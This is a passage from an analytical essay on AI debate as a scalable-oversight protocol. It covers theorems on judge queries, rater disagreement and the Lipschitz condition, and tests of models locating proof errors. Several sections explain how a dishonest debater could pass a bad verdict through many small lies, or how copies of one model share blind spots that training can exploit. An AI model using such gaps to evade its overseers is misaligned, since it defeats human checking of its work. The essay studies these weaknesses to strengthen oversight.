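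How well sampling works also depends on how the conclusion follows from the steps. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of a claim that counts as true if most published papers in a field support it. Suppose two thirds of the papers are listed as supporting the claim, but it is false. Then at least a sixth of all the papers must be falsely listed, so a paper chosen at random from the list has at least a one in four chance of being one of them. Ten checks would catch a lie about 94% of the time. If only 50 out of 99 papers are listed as supporting the claim, a single lie can reverse the result, and nobody can be sure without checking all 50. A transcript of M resembles this second case, but has 100,000 entries, any one of which may be enough to change the verdict.

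The challenger therefore has to check all 100,000 steps, predicting a rater's answer at each one. This is as much checking as before, but a model does it. If the challenger finds the false step in only 60% of false transcripts, the other 40% pass. A more careful judge can't help, because the steps that the judge sees in those debates are correct.

### What is constant and what grows

In Theorem 5.3, the number of human judgements is constant, and in the deterministic protocol it is at most one, however long the argument is. The amount the judge reads isn't constant, because looking up even one entry requires its address, which takes about log T bits when there are T entries (all logarithms here are to base 2). The judge looks up at most about l entries, which gives the bound of l log T.

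*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) finds that the number of queries a judge has to make grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. This is consistent with inspecting a constant number of steps, because each query is one bit that the judge reads, and the bits of the pointer count too. The paper defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the debate transcript together, in a debate where the honest side can always force the right verdict. Its model has no oracle, and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

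Their upper bound uses the same protocol as Theorem 5.3, with a circuit in place of M. A circuit is a fixed network of gates, each of which computes one bit from two others, and its size is the number of gates. One debater writes down the value of every gate. The other points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or to the output gate if its value isn't the one the first debater needs. The judge reads the pointer, which takes log(size) bits, then the gate's value and the values of its two inputs, for a total of log(size) + 3 bits. For a circuit of 131,072 gates, the judge reads 20 bits, 17 for the pointer and three for the gate values.

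Because everyone knows in advance how the gates are wired, the judge doesn't have to rely on the challenger to say which inputs belong to the gate. This version also states that the output must have the value its author is arguing for. It therefore settles both details that the 2023 protocol leaves open.

*Debate is efficient with your time* includes another debate that starts at the output gate and moves down through the circuit, one gate per move, until it reaches a single input bit. The judge reads at most one bit more than the circuit's depth, which is the number of gates on the longest path. That is few reads for a shallow circuit, but a million-gate circuit with a depth of a thousand would take about a thousand reads, compared with 23 for cross-examination.

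No protocol can eliminate the logarithm. A judge uses each bit read to decide where to look next, so with 16 reads there are at most 65,535 places the judge could ever look, whatever the debaters do. If the input has 100,000 bits and each can affect the right answer, the judge can never reach some of them, so the verdict can't depend on those bits and will sometimes be wrong. For such an input of n bits, the judge must therefore read at least log n bits. Letting the judge choose at random hardly helps, since a judge who may err a third of the time still needs at least log n − 3 reads.

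This also explains why the two papers agree. If any of the n characters in a contract can be the fatal one, the judge must be able to look up any of them, and specifying which one takes about log n bits. But the judge then has to inspect only that one place. A rater who spends five minutes on the disputed clause won't notice whether the reference to it took 17 bits or 24.

| | Theorem 5.3 (2023) | Debate query complexity (2026) |
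|---|---|---|
| What is counted | questions to human raters | bits read from the input and the transcript |
| Result | at most one | at most log(size) + 3 |
| Honest debaters | polynomial time | unlimited time |
| Human judgement | an oracle | none |
| Problems covered | those that M can decide in polynomial time with the oracle | PSPACE/poly, with a number of reads proportional to log n |

The last row gives the main result of the 2026 paper. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with an added advice text of polynomial length, which may depend on the size of the input but not on the input itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that PSPACE/poly contains exactly the questions for which a judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n.

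One direction of the proof applies cross-examination to the judge. Any question in PSPACE has a debate of polynomial length that a polynomial-size circuit can judge, but evaluating this circuit might require reading the whole debate. So after the debate, one debater writes down the value of every gate in the circuit, and the other points to a wrong value. The judge checks only that gate.

In the other direction, suppose a judge reads at most *a* log n bits, for some constant *a*. Then there are fewer than nᵃ places where it could look, and the debaters can skip every round it would never read, so the debate has polynomial length. The advice text can include a polynomial-size table of where the judge looks next after each possible sequence of bits. The question is therefore in PSPACE/poly.

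According to the paper's conclusion, an input of a million bits requires "only around 20 queries", whatever the complexity of the problem. That is too optimistic as a general figure. Twenty is about the logarithm of a million and therefore the minimum if every bit matters. The upper bound depends on the size of the circuit and is 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. For harder problems, the constant in front of log n can be larger still. All these numbers are tiny compared with the length of the debate, so the practical conclusion still holds.

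The more important limitation is that the honest debater may need exponential time for the hardest problems in PSPACE. The 2026 paper lists limited debaters and questions to human raters as open problems for its measure. For checking procedures that run in polynomial time, Theorem 5.3 already covers much of this, because its honest debaters are efficient and its judge reads about l log T bits. This 2023 theorem is therefore the better basis for overseeing actual models. The later paper mainly explains why the remaining logarithm can't be avoided.

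### The same device between computers

Computer scientists studied competing provers long before AI debate was proposed. In *Making Games Short (Extended Abstract)*, Feige and Kilian (1997) considered two provers with unlimited computing power trying to convince a polynomial-time referee of opposite claims. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, such games can settle every problem solvable in exponential time if the provers take polynomially many turns. If each prover takes only one turn, simultaneously, the games settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. The proofs of these results rewrite the computation as algebra, which isn't possible when some of its steps are queries to a black box.

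Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, consider a client with a weak computer who wants to use cloud servers but doesn't trust any of them. The client gives the same computation to several servers, and their protocol guarantees the client the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the computation's length. They adapted the protocol to ordinary Windows programs, tested a prototype, Quin, on live cloud servers, and found it efficient for both the servers and the client.

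Their protocol relies on a collision-resistant hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint. The hashes avoid the long messages that are the halving protocol's main drawback, because two computers can compare fingerprints of their memory without sending the memory itself. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), also gives a one-round protocol for a narrower class of computations, extending Feige and Kilian's algebraic techniques.

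Blockchains use the same method to settle disputes about money. Arbitrum executes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and reports the results to it. Repeating all that work on Ethereum would be expensive, so Ethereum accepts a reported result unless someone challenges it. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* explains that when two or more validators (the computers that post and check these results) disagree, they repeatedly split their claims until the dispute concerns one step of execution. Ethereum then executes that single machine operation to determine who is right. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD*, a single honest party that puts up a deposit on the correct result will always win, which is the same kind of guarantee as in Theorem 5.3.

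*A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that such a dispute works only if the participants can produce the machine's state after every instruction as well as the final result. Likewise, if an AI proposer reliably arrives at good contracts but can't write out what M would do at each step, it can't give the challenger any steps to inspect, and this protocol can't confirm that its contracts are good.

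Arbitrum's last step is also easier to check. Its software is deterministic, so only one history is correct, and any machine that executes the disputed instruction gets the same result. In a contract review, the last step may be to judge whether a clause is fair to the supplier, and two careful raters can disagree about that.

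## When people disagree about a step

Suppose one step in a meta-analysis of caffeine and learning is to decide whether a study is clearly flawed, and 75% of statisticians would say it is. The deterministic protocol can't settle this step reliably because its judge asks a single rater. An honest proposer that records "flawed" loses a quarter of the time, and one that records "not flawed" loses three quarters of the time. A long review may contain hundreds of such steps, and a dishonest challenger can pick the one raters disagree on most.

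Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also prove a version of their result with the random oracle, which puts each query to a randomly chosen person. Each query then has a fixed probability of getting a yes, equal to the share of people who would say yes. In the version of their paper published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, they point out that developers who train language models on human feedback already model ratings this way. The two debating models now argue about whether 75% is the right share, rather than whether the study is flawed.

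The share of raters who see a flaw in a step depends on who the raters are. Perhaps 75% of statisticians would see it but only 40% of students would. Whoever sets up the debate has to choose which group the judge will ask, and the models have to predict that group's answers.

### A debate about percentages

The proposer now claims that M accepts with probability at least 2/3, and the challenger disputes this. They go through M's steps in order, one round per step. In round t:

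1. The proposer states the probability that entry t is "yes", given the earlier entries that step t reads.
2. Each model supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum.
3. If the result is no larger than the stated probability, entry t becomes "yes". Otherwise it becomes "no".
4. The challenger may stop the debate if it thinks the stated probability is wrong.

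If the challenger stops the debate at step t, the judge asks many raters the question in that step. The proposer wins if its stated probability is close enough to the share of raters who say yes. Otherwise, the challenger wins. If the challenger never stops the debate, the last entry is the verdict, without any human judgment.

For the caffeine study, the proposer gives a 75% probability that a rater would see a clear flaw. If the two models supply 0.62 and 0.81, the sum is 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43. That is below 0.75, so the entry is "flawed" and M leaves the study out. If the result had been 0.90, M would have kept it. A step of pure arithmetic works the same way, except that its probability is always 0 or 1.

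The random draw prevents the proposer from choosing entries that favor its conclusion. Suppose raters are evenly split on forty of the studies. A proposer arguing that caffeine works could exclude the studies that found no effect and keep those that found a benefit, and it could defend each choice. With a random draw, about half of each kind stay in.

Both models contribute to the draw so that neither can rig it. The result is random if one model picks its number at random and the other picks without seeing it, so an honest model can ensure a fair draw by itself. But if the challenger could see the 0.62 before answering, it could reply 0.30 and force the result to 0.92. The draw therefore requires cross-examination, in which each model gets its opponent's number from a separate copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the other number. A random number generator that everyone trusts would be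 simpler.

A dishonest challenger gains nothing by waiting for an entry it dislikes before stopping the debate, because the judge checks the stated probability, not the entry drawn from it. Such a challenger loses to an honest proposer at least 49 times out of 50.

An honest proposer can lose without making a mistake. If M accepts a good contract 70% of the time, 30% of fair debates about it will end in "reject".

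### Many small lies

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove in Theorem 6.2 that this protocol has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. The judge therefore accepts at least 60% of the time if M accepts with probability above 2/3, and at most 40% of the time if M accepts with probability below 1/3. Theorem 7.2 gives the same guarantees for problems in MAᴼ, once the proposer has output a witness. As in the deterministic case, Theorem 6.2 also applies directly to a particular draft, as long as M accepts that draft with probability above 2/3 or below 1/3.

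A dishonest proposer could tell one big lie, such as stating 95% when the true share is 75%. An honest challenger would then stop the debate, and the raters' answers would expose the lie. The proposer could also tell a small lie, such as stating 75.2%. Detecting it would take an impractical number of raters, but 100,000 such lies that all favour acceptance might add up to a false verdict.

To handle small lies, the proof uses a second oracle, O′, a hypothetical population of raters whose answers have exactly the probabilities the proposer states. Because the draws are fair, the debate produces transcripts with the same probabilities as an honest run of M with O′ in place of O. The proposer's total gain from its small lies is therefore the probability that M accepts with O′ minus the probability that it accepts with O.

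To bound this difference, Brown-Cohen and colleagues need an assumption about M, which they state in Definition 6.1. M is K-Lipschitz at the oracle O if, for every problem x and every other oracle O′:

|P[Mᴼ(x) = 1] − P[Mᴼ′(x) = 1]| < K · max |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|,

where the maximum is over all queries z. If no single probability changes by more than 0.1 percentage points, M's probability of accepting changes by less than K times 0.1 percentage points.

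The protocol uses a number d, which is 150K rounded up to a whole number. As long as every stated probability is within 1/d of the truth, M's acceptance probability shifts by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. So all the small lies together gain the proposer less than 0.7 percentage points. Lies that are larger than this at any step have to be large enough for the challenger and the judge to notice, which determines the tolerances:

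| | In terms of d | If K = 1, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error in an honest proposer's stated probability | 1/(8d) | 0.08 |
| Gap from the raters' share at which the judge rejects | 1/(4d) | 0.17 |
| Gap from its own estimate at which an honest challenger stops the debate | 1/(2d) | 0.33 |
| Lie that an honest challenger almost never misses | 3/(4d) | 0.50 |
| Limit for the nearby oracle O′ | 1/d | 0.67 |

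The tolerances differ to leave room for sampling error, and they are tight. In the caffeine example with K = 1, a proposer that states 75% wins the dispute only if between 74.83% and 75.17% of the raters see a flaw.

The honest models have to be just as precise. In the proof, they estimate each probability from simulated raters' answers. With 100,000 steps and K = 1, this takes about 70 million answers per step. A model that could state the share directly wouldn't need the simulated answers, but it would still have to know that 75.0% of statisticians see the flaw rather than 75.2%, and it seems that no one can predict human opinion nearly that precisely.

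Both guarantees come from adding up the probabilities of error. For a false claim, M may accept with probability up to 1/3, and small lies can raise that by at most 1/150. The proof adds 1/25 for the chance that a big lie gets past the challenger or the judge, and 1/50 for the chance that the challenger stops the debate over a small lie that the raters can't confirm. The total is exactly 2/5. For a true claim, a similar calculation gives at least 63%, which the theorem rounds down to 3/5. Most of the error comes from M, and the debate adds less than 7 percentage points.

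The printed proof doesn't address a proposer that gives different probabilities for the same query. It could state 74.9% the first time a query comes up and 75.1% the next time, depending on what would help it. An oracle gives each query a single probability, so no single O′ can match both statements. This inconsistency is harmless if every query includes all earlier entries of the transcript, because then no query comes up twice. The condition on K must then also hold for oracles whose answers depend on those earlier entries.

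### How much a small error can change

Brown-Cohen and colleagues justify the Lipschitz condition by comparing two statistics about a population's answers to a yes-or-no question. Small errors in each person's probability of saying yes barely change the mean, but they can completely change the XOR, which is 1 if the number of yes answers is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, if a thousand people are all certain to say no, the XOR is 0. If each of them has a 0.1% chance of saying yes, the XOR is 1 about 43% of the time. Estimates of human opinion always contain small errors, so the researchers argue that there is little point in running such a sensitive procedure accurately, even if one could ask real people every question.

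This is convincing for XOR, but the same condition also rules out the far more natural procedure of accepting something only if every part of it passes. A mathematical proof is correct only if every step is, and a contract review might approve a draft only if every clause passes. The paper notes that K is at most proportional to T but doesn't calculate K for procedures like these, so the calculations below start from the definition of K.

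**Every step must hold.** Suppose M asks one rater about each of 100,000 steps and accepts only if every answer is yes. If all raters would approve every step, M always accepts. If 99.999% of raters would approve each step, M accepts with probability 0.99999 to the power 100,000, which is about 37%. Lowering the approval rate for each step by 0.001 percentage points therefore lowers the probability that M accepts by about 63 percentage points. For smaller changes, the ratio of the change in M's acceptance probability to the change in the approval rate approaches 100,000, so K is about T.

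The number of judgements in Theorem 6.2 is proportional to K², so here it grows with T². Even without the constant factor, that is 10 billion judgements, compared with 100,000 for a person who carried out the full review. The debate can save human work on long arguments only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

A single large vote is enough to make M too sensitive. Suppose M asks T questions and accepts if more than half of the answers are yes. If opinion is evenly divided, K is about 0.8 times the square root of T, so K² grows in proportion to T and the debate saves nothing. If M instead accepts with a probability equal to the share of yes answers, K stays at about 1. But a debate is hardly needed in that case, because the judge could estimate the share by asking a few of the questions at random.

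**A clear majority on every step.** Suppose instead that at least 90% of raters agree on each of the 100,000 questions. M samples 207 answers to each question, takes the majority, and again accepts only if every step holds. If the share of raters giving each answer shifts by less than 20 percentage points, at least 70% still give the majority answer. The chance that any of the 100,000 votes differs from the raters' majority answer is then below 0.7%, and M's acceptance probability changes by less than a fiftieth of the shift. A shift of 20 points or more might change that probability by as much as 1, which is at most five times the shift, so K is at most 5.

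This also holds for longer arguments if M repeats each question slightly more often. Doubling the number of questions adds only about nine repetitions to each, because the number of repetitions needed grows with the logarithm of T. The repetitions increase M's queries from 100,000 to 20.7 million, but the models predict the answers and the judge asks only about the disputed one.

| How M combines the answers | K | Judgements needed, apart from the constant |
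|---|---|---|
| Accept with a probability equal to the share of yes answers | 1 | constant |
| One vote over all T answers, with opinion evenly divided | about 0.8√T | grows with T |
| Ask once about each step, and all must hold | about T | grows with T² |
| XOR of all answers | about T | grows with T² |
| Take a repeated vote on each step, with a 90% majority, and all must hold | at most 5 | constant |

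So M is too sensitive because it lets a single rater decide each step, not because it requires every step to hold. No sensible review of 100,000 steps would rely on one rater per step.

The majority has to be clear, though. If raters are evenly split on a step, a tiny shift can reverse the vote, and adding raters makes the vote more sensitive to that shift. M could require 80% agreement instead of 50%, but then the same problem would affect steps where about 80% of raters agree. An honest proposer can often avoid this problem, because it writes the witness and can reword a clause until nearly everyone reads it the same way.

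Later protocols have similar conditions. One, stability, limits how much the main claim can depend on small changes in the probabilities of subclaims. Another, robustness, requires the verdict to stay the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change.

### Twenty million judgements

In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call for tight bounds on the precise number of queries to human judgement. Their informal theorem on the slides then gives this number as O(1), which means a constant, and doesn't mention K. The full theorem says O(K²), and the protocol states the number exactly. After the challenger stops the debate, the judge collects

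r = 192 d² ln 100

answers to the disputed question. The logarithm here is the natural one, since the proof uses a bound with powers of e. With K = 1, d is 150 and r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million.

At five minutes each, the 19.9 million judgements needed for one disputed step would take about 1.7 million hours, or 800 years of one person's full-time work. Reading the whole 100,000-step argument at the same rate would take about four years. The number of judgements stays the same however long the argument is, even at a trillion steps. The debate therefore requires fewer judgements than a full reading only if the argument has more than 19.9 million steps that need human judgement, or about two billion if K is 10.

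The paper's 2023 and ICML versions give the same formulas for d and r, but both mention a Lean formalization that uses different constants and advise unsure readers to "trust the formalized constants". Irving (2023) announced this formalization in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*. Neither his post nor the project's description gives the constants, which are in the code. The figure of 19.9 million therefore applies to the printed protocol, and the formalized one may need a different number.

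Lean has checked the correctness of the main protocol but not everything in the paper. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's description, the code doesn't cover memory use, and it measures time only by counting oracle queries. The formalized protocol also differs from the printed one in some details:

- A random source outside the two models produces each draw, so they don't need to combine numbers.
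- The challenger has to accept or reject a stated probability before the draw, so it can't wait to see the entry.
- The Lipschitz condition applies to the problem under debate and not to all problems at once, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. A contract can qualify even if M would be too sensitive on other contracts.
- At each step, the code gives the models and the judge the whole string of earlier entries, so a question that comes up twice counts as two different queries.

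The Lean proof is good evidence that the method is mathematically sound. But the theorem assumes that people's judgements behave like independent draws with fixed probabilities, so the proof can't show that they do.

### How many raters a real debate would need

Brown-Cohen and colleagues aimed to show only that the number of answers is constant, so they had no reason to make it small. They chose round numbers that make the errors add up to 2/5, and much of the 19.9 million comes from these choices. For example, they use a general bound on sampling error with a 3 in the denominator of the exponent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative, gives an exponent six times as large, so the judge would need only about 3.3 million answers for the same guarantee.

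The Lipschitz condition adds many more unnecessary judgements. In the case with 90% majorities, K is at most 5, and the printed formula gives about 497 million judgements. The formula assumes that the verdict moves in proportion to the errors, so it requires all stated probabilities to be accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point. But in this case the verdict hardly moves until the shares have shifted by 20 points. The proof uses K only to show that small lies change M's acceptance probability by less than 1/150, and that is already true here with d = 5. The formula then gives about 22,000 judgements, and using Hoeffding's inequality reduces this to about 3,700. That would take around 300 hours for one step, which is a lot of work but no longer unreasonable.

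If every step has such a clear majority, the deterministic protocol can replace the stochastic one. The oracle's answer is then defined as whatever most people would say. Because this answer is fixed, the judge only has to find the majority view on the disputed step. With 90% agreement, a vote among five raters finds it more than 99% of the time. The judge then needs 25 minutes of human work, and the models have to predict only the majority's answer, not the exact percentage of people who would give it.

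The stochastic protocol is therefore most useful when people are nearly evenly split on some steps and the final verdict barely depends on those steps. In a meta-analysis of forty studies, for example, raters may disagree about whether to exclude a few of them. A majority vote can't settle those steps reliably, but the combined result is about the same either way. If the result does depend on those few studies, M's acceptance probability may well lie between 1/3 and 2/3, and then neither protocol gives the user a reliable answer. In that case the evidence is inconclusive, and a meta-analyst would report it as such.

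In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that earlier work hadn't analysed how much human effort oversight takes in practice. Their analysis counts the bits a judge reads but doesn't account for disagreement among raters, so it doesn't improve on the 19.9 million figure. A good estimate of the number of raters per disputed step would need data on how much people disagree about such steps.

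### From 60% to 99%

When Irving announced the formalization, Kevin Buzzard, who later examined some of OpenAI's manuscripts, asked whether the 3/5 in the theorem meant marks out of five. Irving answered that these were probabilities of success and that the only important thing was that they were above one half. (The Lean version counts a correct rejection as a success, so it gives 3/5 for soundness as well.)

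Repeating the debate and taking a majority vote makes the verdict more reliable, as long as the right side wins each debate with probability above one half. If that probability is 60%, the majority is right about 85% of the time after 25 debates, 98% after 101 and 99% after 131. Each debate needs fresh random draws and, if the challenger stops it, fresh raters. Changing strategy between debates doesn't help a dishonest model, since the 60% holds against any strategy.

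131 debates could require 2.6 billion judgements, at up to 19.9 million each. Repeating M inside a single debate requires far fewer. Suppose a new procedure runs M 101 times and accepts if most of the runs do. If M accepts a good draft two thirds of the time, the new procedure accepts it more than 99.9% of the time, and small lies hardly change this. The transcript is about a hundred times as long, but only the models have to produce and check it. By the same calculation as in the proof, one debate about the new procedure gives the right verdict about 94% of the time for a false claim and 96% for a true one. Three such debates raise both figures to about 99%.

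Adding more raters helps only if their errors are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* makes this point about majority votes in a related protocol. If five raters all learned contract law from a textbook that is wrong about indemnity clauses, asking fifty more people who learned from the same book won't reveal the mistake.

Repetition matters more for someone who has to rely on one verdict than for training. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same research, defines effective supervision as giving a model the same incentives that unlimited human judgement would give it. A proposer that wins 60% of debates with good contracts and at most 40% with bad ones does better on average by writing good ones. The noise in single debates slows training but largely averages out over many contracts.

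This doesn't justify asking only a few raters, however. If 75% of all raters would say yes, the share in a sample of 25 will typically be within 17 percentage points of that. The judge has to allow for this error, or honest proposers would often lose. But a dishonest proposer can then misstate every probability by a similar amount without losing a dispute, and these misstatements don't cancel out because they all favour the same side. Whether they are enough to get a bad contract accepted depends on how large the majorities are and how M combines them.

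## Whether the opposing model can find the wrong step

All these calculations about raters apply only after the challenger has named a step. If it names a correct step in a bad contract, the raters will say the step is correct, however many of them the judge asks, and the contract will pass. In the theorems, an honest challenger rarely or never makes this mistake because it can query the oracle to learn how people would judge each step. Real models have to predict those judgements, and their predictions are sometimes wrong.

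### One flaw and a hundred false alarms

Suppose a false transcript in the deterministic protocol has 100,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. A challenger that predicts raters' answers with 99.9% accuracy will almost certainly flag the wrong step, but it will also flag about 100 correct ones. The protocol lets it name only one location. If it has no basis for choosing among the 101 flagged steps, it will name the real flaw about 1% of the time, and the judge will accept the bad contract the other 99%.

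For an even chance of winning when the argument has 100,000 steps, the challenger can have only about one false alarm, so it needs an accuracy of 99.999%. With ten million steps, it needs 99.99999%. The number of human judgements can stay constant as arguments get longer only if the challenger's accuracy keeps rising.

The challenger in the proof of Theorem 5.3 runs M itself and compares its transcript with the proposer's. If a fallible challenger did this and got the fee in entry 40 wrong, its transcript might differ from the proposer's at every later entry that depends on the fee. It should instead check each entry against the proposer's earlier entries, so that one mistaken prediction causes only one false alarm.

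Even an honest proposer with 99.9% accuracy gets about 100 entries wrong in its transcript for a good contract. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the challenger objects to about 200 entries and is correct on about half of them. For a bad contract, where the proposer adds one lie, the challenger is correct on about 101 of 201. A randomly chosen objection therefore succeeds 50% of the time against the good contract and 50.2% against the bad one, so the user learns almost nothing from the verdict.

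This changes if both debaters are copies of one model, because they then make the same mistakes. The challenger agrees with every entry that the proposer wrote in good faith, so it objects only to deliberate lies. Neither copy notices errors in the 100 or so steps where both mispredict people, and training that rewards the proposer for getting its drafts accepted will tend to move its errors to those steps.

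### How often models find the first error

Researchers have mostly measured error finding in mathematics, where experts can usually agree on the first wrong step of a solution. ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark, consists largely of problems with a single short answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 80 problems from recent olympiads and similar competitions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, and mathematicians labelled each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect. The labelling took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step, including several rounds of review.

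Pandit and colleagues then asked 29 models to find the first error in each solution, or to report that there was none. They scored each model by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, so a model that approves everything gets zero. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which was trained to grade steps, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on these solutions. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

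*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 350 olympiad proofs and 200 university-level proofs. It reports plain accuracy and an "exact" score, which gives credit only if the model finds the first wrong step or correctly reports that there is none.

| Test | Model | Is there an error? | Where is the first one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues, balanced F1 | GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
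| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, olympiad proofs, accuracy | GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 72.3% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 70.9% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 71.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, university proofs, accuracy | GPT-5.4 | 87.0% | 75.0% |

The last column matters more for a debate, because a challenger that rightly suspects a transcript but names a correct step still loses. It isn't exactly the challenger's chance of winning, because the accuracy figures also give credit for recognising correct proofs, and a transcript may contain a second false step that the challenger could win by naming. But Pandit and colleagues also count a step as incorrect if it merely builds on an earlier mistake. In a debate, such a step counts as correct, so a challenger that named it would lose.

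How a model is asked to find the error also affects how well it does. When Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5 grade every step and took the first rejected step as its answer, its score for locating the error rose from 69.7 to 75.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about ten points, but several weaker models got worse.

These solutions average only about nine steps. The two averages that Pandit and colleagues report for GPT-5's step-by-step grading imply that it rejected at least 5.7% of the correct steps. At that rate, a transcript of 100,000 steps would produce more than 5,000 false alarms. The steps of M should be easier to judge than olympiad steps, since many only compare two entries. But the error rate would have to fall more than fiftyfold to match the 99.9% accuracy in the example, and another hundredfold to give the challenger an even chance of finding the wrong step.

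Weak models mostly err in the other direction, by approving wrong steps. In tests by Pandit and colleagues, weaker models approved more steps, and the weakest approved nearly all of them. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, approved the step without mentioning the gap. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that check whole proofs. Every model was less accurate on incorrect proofs than on correct ones, and models sometimes recognised that a proof was wrong but failed to locate the error.

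### Errors in research papers

Results on research mathematics are closer to the 722 manuscripts. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 papers whose authors later announced a correction to a specific lemma or theorem, with 109 known errors. They pooled the objections from eight readings of each paper by GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.4. The model still missed roughly 40% of the known errors and raised several objections per paper that matched none of them. Some of these objections may be right, because authors don't announce every mistake.

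Another test used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems that mathematicians had refereed in detail. Thirteen of the proofs were flawed, with 24 errors in total. GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these tests, found 54% of the errors in one reading, and 76% of its objections were correct. So a challenger that picked one of these objections at random would usually name a real error. But in a transcript of 100,000 steps, there would be so many false alarms that the real flaw would be hard to find among them.

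Barkallah and colleagues improved on this by having the model first rewrite the proof as separate modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. The model then checked each module separately, assuming that the results the module relied on were correct. With the same model, GPT-5.5, this raised the share of errors found from 54% to 66%, and 77% of the objections were correct.

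In one olympiad solution, an earlier result showed only that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which is a much stronger claim. The model found the difference once the rewritten proof put the earlier result next to the lemma.

A transcript of M already has this form, because every step comes with the entries it reads. This is a reason to expect challengers to do better on transcripts than on ordinary proofs. Wang and colleagues' system also splits proofs into small steps, and checks some of them in Lean. It raised GPT-5.4's exact accuracy on the olympiad proofs from 72.3% to 81.4%, but reached only 60.9% without the small steps. Isolating a step helps only if the step comes with everything it relies on. When Barkallah and colleagues had the model grade each step of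 an ordinary solution in isolation, it did worse than with the modules.

Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a step's correctness doesn't depend on what raters think. A challenger reviewing a contract, by contrast, has to predict people's opinions. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range, with five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked its errors. On some of these tasks, experts did better than the best models tested.

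### Ranking objections and asking for second opinions

Instead of choosing at random among its 101 objections, a challenger can give every step a suspicion score and name the step with the highest. Suppose the scores of correct and false steps follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that a cut-off halfway between them misclassifies 0.1% of each kind. Among 100,000 steps, the false one then has the highest score about 96% of the time, so the challenger wins about 96% of debates instead of 1%, with the same 99.9% accuracy as before.

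This works only if the challenger assigns higher confidence to the real flaw than to its false alarms. Wang and colleagues' system gives each small step a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and more than 80% of the scores fall below 0.2 or above 0.8. If a hundred steps all score close to 1, ranking them is barely better than guessing. The system starts from the earliest suspicious step, not the one with the highest score.

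A second challenger could also help, because the two could name the step they both object to. If each has 99.9% accuracy and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly object to the same correct step only once in a million steps. In a transcript of 100,000 steps, they would share 0.1 false alarms on average, and both would notice the real flaw 99.8% of the time.

In practice, repeated checks by one model are far from independent. Pandit and colleagues took 4 to 16 quick gradings from gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, and used the majority verdict on each step, which barely improved its grading. Giving the model more time to think in a single grading raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9. Barkallah and colleagues pooled GPT-5.5's objections from repeated readings of the refereed research proofs. The extra readings added hardly any errors to those already found, so the model must have kept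 missing the same ones. With modules, repetition raised the share of errors found from 66% to 71%.

Challengers from different companies may miss fewer of the same mistakes, but they still miss some of the same ones. Pandit and colleagues used solutions from three models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were the hardest to catch, both for Gemini itself and for GPT-5.

The judge could also look at all 101 objections. At five minutes each, that would take about eight and a half hours, compared with 8,300 hours for the full review, but the number of human judgements would then grow with the length of the argument. Checking them all also requires a nearly perfect proposer, since the judge would find its innocent mistakes as well.

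Brown-Cohen and colleagues' open question about debaters with an approximately correct oracle covers two kinds of error. A model's predictions might all be slightly off, or they might be exactly right on most steps and completely wrong on a few. Theorem 6.2 already allows for the first kind if the errors are tiny, but not the second, because one large error is enough to lose a dispute.

To handle occasional large errors, the protocol could let the proposer correct an entry and recompute everything that depends on it. The debate would continue until the challenger ran out of objections or had made too many bad ones. A good contract would still be accepted after corrections that don't matter to the verdict, but the proposer of a bad one would eventually have to correct the entry its acceptance depended on. With about 100 innocent mistakes on each side, this might take 200 judgements, or 17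 hours. The revised protocol would need a new proof, and the number of judgements would again depend on the length of the argument.

### What training rewards

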